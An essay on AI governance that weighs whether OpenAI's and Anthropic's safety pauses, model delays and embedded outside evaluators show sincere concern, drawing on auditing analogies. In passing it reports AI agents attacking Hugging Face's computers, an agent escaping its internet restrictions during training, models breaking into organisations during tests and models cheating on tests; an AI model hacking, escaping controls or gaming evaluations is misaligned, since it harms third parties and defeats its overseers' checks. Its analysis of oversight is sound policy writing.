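After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models more broadly. It released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses.

Both pauses probably cost a lot, since they diverted expensive chips and researchers to other work. But any company whose agents had just attacked a stranger's computers would have had to find out why before continuing. Its lawyers would have insisted on this even if nobody there cared about catastrophe. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI is not reckless, but they barely help to distinguish a sincere company from a strategic one, since a sincere company would be perhaps 1.1 times as likely to pause.

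Shelving a finished product is more informative about a company's sincerity. On September 28, OpenAI halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour, according to KTVU.

OpenAI had a replacement ready by November 19, when Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models. If Astra filled the commercial role meant for GPT-6.1, OpenAI lost about three to seven weeks of sales of a better model, depending on when in October it would have released GPT-6.1. It must also have written off some of its work on GPT-6.1.

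The replacement seems to behave better in at least one respect. In tests by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself. A model that cheats on tasks is probably also more likely to exceed its authority, though the two aren't the same. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz thought GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but in many ways less useful. OpenAI may have given up some usefulness for better behaviour, or its engineers may just have made mistakes.

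A company with purely commercial motives could also have shelved GPT-6.1. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that does things they haven't authorised, and another break-in so soon after Hugging Face could have been ruinous. OpenAI also signed the White House accord the day after the halt, and releasing GPT-6.1 would almost immediately have put at risk the promise it made there about unintended hacking. Still, companies under pressure often release a flawed product and hope to fix it later, whereas OpenAI listened to its researchers. It deserves some credit for that, so the ratio is about 1.5.

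### What Anthropic's delay cost

In August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. It was responding to its own accidents, in which its models had broken into three organisations during tests, so this is about as weak a sign of sincerity as OpenAI's training pauses.

The measures Amodei described on November 30 are harder to explain this way. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior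 team leaders. Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. All these figures come from Anthropic.

Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they were a year ago. If so, they now improve about as much in six weeks as they did in 12 weeks then.

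If the next model would raise Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate by 10%, a six-week delay would cost the company roughly $780 million in revenue, about 140 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. The cost would be about $390 million if the increase were 5%, and about $1.6 billion if it were 20%.

The true cost is probably lower. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei says will make up for part of the delay. Chips that aren't training a new model can also serve paying customers. Anthropic wouldn't lose most of the money until the new model would have gone on sale, and by then a rival's delay might have offset its own.

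Anthropic also gets something in return. Its shares had fallen below their $83 offer price in late November, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but rose on the day of the essay. The Bulgarian site Actualno, citing CNBC, puts the day's rise at 5%, or about $65 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion. If the announcement caused even 2% of that gain, shareholders gained more on paper than the middle estimate of what the delay cost. But nobody knows how much of the gain it caused, and Anthropic had chosen the delay by October without knowing how investors would react.

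The reassigned staff cost less than the delay. If there are 150 of them, they make up just under 3% of Anthropic's workforce and, at a guess of $1 million each, cost $150 million a year. Many of them are doing work that Anthropic needs for ordinary business reasons. Its model weights are among its most valuable property, and a thief could use them to compete with it. A company that had just found 18,000 security problems would want more security staff even if it had no fear of AI. Moving people to alignment research is better evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic hasn't said how many of them are doing that.

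Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough to continue. The blogger accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in its prospectus would carry legal risk. But outsiders can't tell whether the schedule would have slipped anyway, since large training runs often start late. If this one had a 30% chance of starting in January anyway, the expected cost of the decision falls by 30%.

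Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9. Actualno notes that Anthropic and OpenAI defend such releases by saying they want to moderate the pace of development, not stop it. That defense is consistent, but it means neither company has yet accepted a long period in which its rivals sell better models.

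Going ahead with the delay without a clear lead does count in Anthropic's favour. Mowshowitz wrote in mid-November that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Under its February policy, Anthropic could have cited this as a reason to start training on time.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's own 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve later ones is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. At present, it also slows research only slightly, because researchers can go on using older models. Suppose the new model would let them work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old one, they would do work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back about 2.3 days. On the same assumption, a legally required wait of 75 days would set them back 12.5 days. Both delays would be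 greater if each new model sped up research by more than 20%.

Safety research is exempt from the wait, but Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and much of it overlaps with work that makes models more capable. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. The wait hardly counts as a sacrifice, and its ratio is barely above 1, but Congress could learn something from it about whether a longer wait is workable.

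### What the government would have required anyway

Some of the year's delays were involuntary. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked it to, so that officials could assess what the model could do. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These restrictions are not evidence of either company's sincerity, although complying with them cost money.

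This makes one of Anthropic's November measures hard to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei spoke of "costly delays". If Anthropic expected officials to object to a release, it may have lost little by holding the model back first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before any advanced model's release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

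Government pressure increased after the essay. That week the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and members of Congress proposed two strong new bills. But these events can't explain Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, because the company had already disclosed it to investors on October 26, before the midterm elections. Better explanations might be the summer's incidents, which showed every developer that its models might escape a test, and Anthropic's need to protect its weights.

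Together, the delay, the wait and the staff transfers have a ratio of about 1.7. In Anthropic's position, perhaps half of sincere companies would have done something similar, as would perhaps 30% of strategic ones, since they too would value better security and a good reputation. Giving each measure a separate ratio would exaggerate the evidence, because Anthropic presented them as parts of one plan. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January. A second postponement would be much better evidence of sincerity, since it would cost more and come after the company had already earned most of the praise.

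Even if Anthropic is sincere about the danger, six weeks may not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement. Amodei apparently believes developers can make AI safe much sooner. If Lifland is right, Anthropic could keep every promise it made in November, at considerable expense, and still reduce the danger very little.

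## How companies treat the evaluators they invite in

A company that wants outsiders to examine its models can let them in without waiting for Congress. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. That excuse is much weaker for outside evaluation, which takes some staff time and risks leaks or an embarrassing report but doesn't stop a company from selling its best model.

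An invitation doesn't guarantee scrutiny, though, because the company may still control what its guests see and say. An evaluator can be independent in some respects and dependent in others, so it helps to ask six separate questions:

- Who selects the evaluator? A company will tend to pick one it expects to get on with.
- Who pays? Payment includes free use of the company's models as well as cash.
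- What can the evaluator inspect? A finished model reveals less than training records and conversations with staff.
- How long does it stay? A short visit can miss problems that appear during training.
- Who decides what it publishes?
- Who can retaliate? A company can end the arrangement, withdraw free access or punish employees who talk too much.

### Anthropic, METR and SecureBio

METR worked with developers informally for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said companies had given it non-public access and computing credits but had no formal arrangement for it to evaluate their models. Anthropic later gave METR more access, providing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a pilot review in 2025 (METR, 2025). When METR reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that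 the public could not read and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic went much further by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about the architecture leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's embedded team can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

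Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None announced | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR's right to publish is the most valuable part of the deal. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance by Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted text. That gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a complaint from METR could attract more attention than the missing passage.

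SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in a much weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it can't publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic has good reason to keep instructions for making a pathogen out of print, but it could do that by redacting them. The power to block publication entirely also lets Anthropic withhold an unwelcome conclusion about one of the dangers it cites most often when it asks for a law. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

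Anthropic did not offer METR these terms at first. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On October 14, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, and Anthropic announced the deal the next day. Anthropic may have agreed because the arguments persuaded it or because it disliked the press coverage.

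Companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for what companies tell it, but METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in the first and probed METR's systems in the second. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, so each METR evaluator would have to keep up with almost 900 people. Unlike a bank, which can't ask its examiners to leave, Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, though people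 would notice if it did so after a bad report.

The deal is still better evidence of sincerity than most of Anthropic's announcements. Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus and could use the good publicity, so perhaps 30% of strategic companies in its position would have accepted terms this open, compared with perhaps 60% of sincere ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of sincerity. The ratio would be higher if Anthropic had let somebody else choose the evaluator.

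### OpenAI's narrower invitation

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine its internal records. METR reported on August 26 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The assessment made OpenAI look worse than the company's first announcement had. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*.

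OpenAI had also cooperated with CAISI before that. In 2025 the agency found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf, and combined them with another trick to take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the attack. The case is a useful example of outside testing, although a company has less to fear from a report of a flaw it can fix than from a finding that its whole approach is unsafe.

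In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four organisations. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
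- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025. OpenAI still let Goodfire in, which suggests it didn't select only organisations under its influence.

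Many safety researchers think the agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. Without it, evaluators can miss problems that are common knowledge among staff but were never put in a report.

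Under Apollo's published terms, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but it can't ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

Evaluators also have difficulty publishing what employees tell them. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped an important safety test. Under terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company time to identify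 the engineer.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI picked four good evaluators and that the programme is worth having, but that it doesn't keep Altman's promise. He also points out that OpenAI justified the programme by citing the less demanding White House accord and didn't mention the promise.

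The announcement came in the same week that California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", so OpenAI had an obvious reason to want to look supervised. But it still gave credible critics access to unreleased models and the right to publish. A ratio of about 1.2 seems fair for now. Apollo's four months should end around March 2027, and OpenAI will then have to show whether this arrangement was a first step towards Altman's promise or a replacement for it.

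### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

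Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he invites OpenAI to write directly to the three fired researchers with any specific concerns, but predicts that it won't because, he says, the stated reason was a pretext. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers say in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that other employees would conclude they could be fired next if they worked closely with outside groups.

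OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but doesn't describe it. It denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

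Either side could be telling the truth. An employee can mishandle secrets while talking to a respectable evaluator, and a company that lets evaluators in needs rules about what its staff may give them. A company that resented a damaging report could also use those rules as an excuse to fire someone. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, says most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's track record. Their reaction is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened in this case.

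The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it hasn't. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The November agreements included METR again. But cutting METR off after the dismissals would have looked terrible, so OpenAI might have kept working with it for that reason alone.

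Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals probably make evaluators less useful. An engineer who knows that OpenAI fired METR's main contact and keeps a list of people who may speak freely to Apollo will hesitate to mention a problem. OpenAI could reduce this fear without publishing personnel files by letting an outside arbitrator examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. Until something like that happens, the dismissals are weak evidence against OpenAI's sincerity, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 0.8.

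### Google, Meta and xAI

The other developers have said less about the access they give. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Google and Meta took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in METR's pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape control. xAI has given METR access to models and free use of them.

Google DeepMind has also tried a way of testing models in which, its researchers write, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests. If a developer sees the questions, it can train its next model to answer them, and a government may not want to reveal which attacks it worries about. The method protects the test, but an evaluator doesn't learn from it how Google trained the model or what its staff think.

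None of the three appears to have publicly offered an outside evaluator the access that METR has at Anthropic. Google and Meta haven't asked for compulsory evaluation as insistently as Anthropic and OpenAI have, so they are harder to accuse of hypocrisy. They will still have to let auditors in when Illinois's annual audits begin in January 2028.

### Why UK AISI missed some models

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as one of two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model. Anthropic could appear to be avoiding one of the best testers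 in the world while calling for testing.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

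A company that welcomed British testing and one that dreaded it would probably both have agreed to the White House's request. After June's export controls, Anthropic also knew what could happen if it refused. The companies' agreement is therefore almost no evidence about their sincerity. Their earlier conduct is more informative. Anthropic let the American and British institutes jointly test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and published reports showed that the model sometimes gave answers its safeguards should have blocked (FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*). UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in 2026. If the White House drops its request, it will be easy to see whether the companies promptly return to the institute.

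The episode exposes a weakness in voluntary access. UK AISI is well funded and does not depend on developers for money, but a developer or a foreign government can still keep a model from it.

### Is METR tied to Anthropic?

David Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In a Townhall column, Erickson tries to trace those ties. He names Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also invested in Anthropic and has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Erickson expects officials to take advice from nonprofits that such donors support, with METR as the evaluator inside the building.

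Some of this is true. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant of $548,000 with Tallinn as the source, most of it in matching funds. But that grant is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR says it raised in the six months to August 2026. METR also got about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)).

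METR's list contains other links to Anthropic that the column didn't mention. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic's first round, and some individual donors come from Jane Street, a trading firm that has owned Anthropic shares. METR doesn't list Moskovitz's foundation among its current funders, but in 2022 the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, was once a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

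METR and Anthropic come from the same small community, and Sacks is right that this matters. People who share friends and assumptions may overlook the same mistakes, even when no money is involved. METR also recruits from the same pool of researchers as the developers do, so some of its staff may hope to work at Anthropic.

The argument from donors is weaker. Erickson himself writes in his column that groups with money from Tallinn's fund were the first to spread Jacob Coxon's attack on Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that Tallinn uses his donations to protect his shares. Erickson also mistakenly writes that Moskovitz, rather than Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round.

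METR has tightened its rules as well. Its founder once said it was open to donations from developers' employees within limits, for example if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its budget (Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*). METR now refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier developers, takes no money from AI companies, and says it discloses unavoidable conflicts in the relevant reports.

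That rule became more important when Anthropic went public. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* warns that Anthropic's staff could become the main funders of the organisations that watch over it, since its co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. METR's ban covers direct gifts, but it is less clear whether it covers employees' gifts to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. Other evaluators may have looser rules.

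METR's free access to the companies' models probably puts more pressure on it than Tallinn's grant does. METR uses that access for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew it after a harsh report, METR would have to buy access or do less work. Working with several developers protects METR from any one of them, but not from a shared preference for gentle evaluators.

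The best reply to Sacks is METR's published work. METR found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, months before it did the same at OpenAI. This doesn't prove that METR is as hard on Anthropic as it should be. A second evaluator without those ties could repeat part of METR's work, but it would have to be chosen carefully, since even UK AISI funds METR.

### What happens when the client pays the auditor

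Other industries have much more experience of companies choosing and paying their own examiners. Until around 1970, investors paid for credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The agencies then began to charge the borrowers instead. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, examines corporate bonds from the 1970s. While Moody's charged borrowers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began to charge borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

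The consequences were much worse when the products were harder to understand. The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), from the official US investigation of the 2008 crash, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them. The rating agencies also used bad models and misjudged the housing market, so the fees don't explain the whole failure.

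The energy company Enron shows how a client can put pressure on individual people at its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, which had destroyed documents about its Enron work, collapsed the next year after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned.

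Andersen's collapse shows that an auditor's concern for its reputation is not a sufficient safeguard. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay for the audit. The same concern applies to firms such as Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic has chosen as an evaluator. If a consultancy like Accenture hopes to sell a developer other services, an unwelcome report could lose it those sales as well as the evaluation fee.

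The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once:

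- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that had failed. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference wasn't just due to better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

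The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might have had little effect if nobody had checked the readings. AI evaluation is also harder to check. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, and a second team can rerun a hacking test, but nobody can directly measure whether an evaluator was right to judge a model's safeguards adequate.

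### How the companies' proposals compare

Anthropic's June remedies for evaluator shopping resemble the changes in Gujarat, and its official ratings of evaluators could partly replace the repeated measurements used there. But by default a developer would still hire its own examiner, as the plants did under Gujarat's failed system. The same is true of OpenAI's annual audit, but not of the tests it proposes that CAISI run.

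Anthropic's October draft bill relies on a rule that an evaluator's pay can't depend on its results. This would stop crude bribery, but an evaluator can still want to please a client to keep its business. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for ten years. If a harsh report makes it 30 percentage points more likely to lose the client immediately, the report costs it $600,000 on average, or three years' profit. If an agency assigns evaluators at random, the report doesn't affect who gets next year's work.

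Companies may resist random assignment for reasons other than wanting a lenient examiner. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If only three were qualified, a developer would still get its favourite a third of the time. Each new evaluator would also need months to learn the developer's systems, and could leak its secrets. But these objections apply more to changing evaluators often than to letting someone else choose them. An agency could randomly assign an evaluator for three years and then draw again.

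None of this needs a new law. Anthropic or OpenAI could pay into a fund now and let an outside body, such as a university consortium, pick the evaluator and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. The fees would be trivial for either company. So far both have chosen their own evaluators, including some very good ones.
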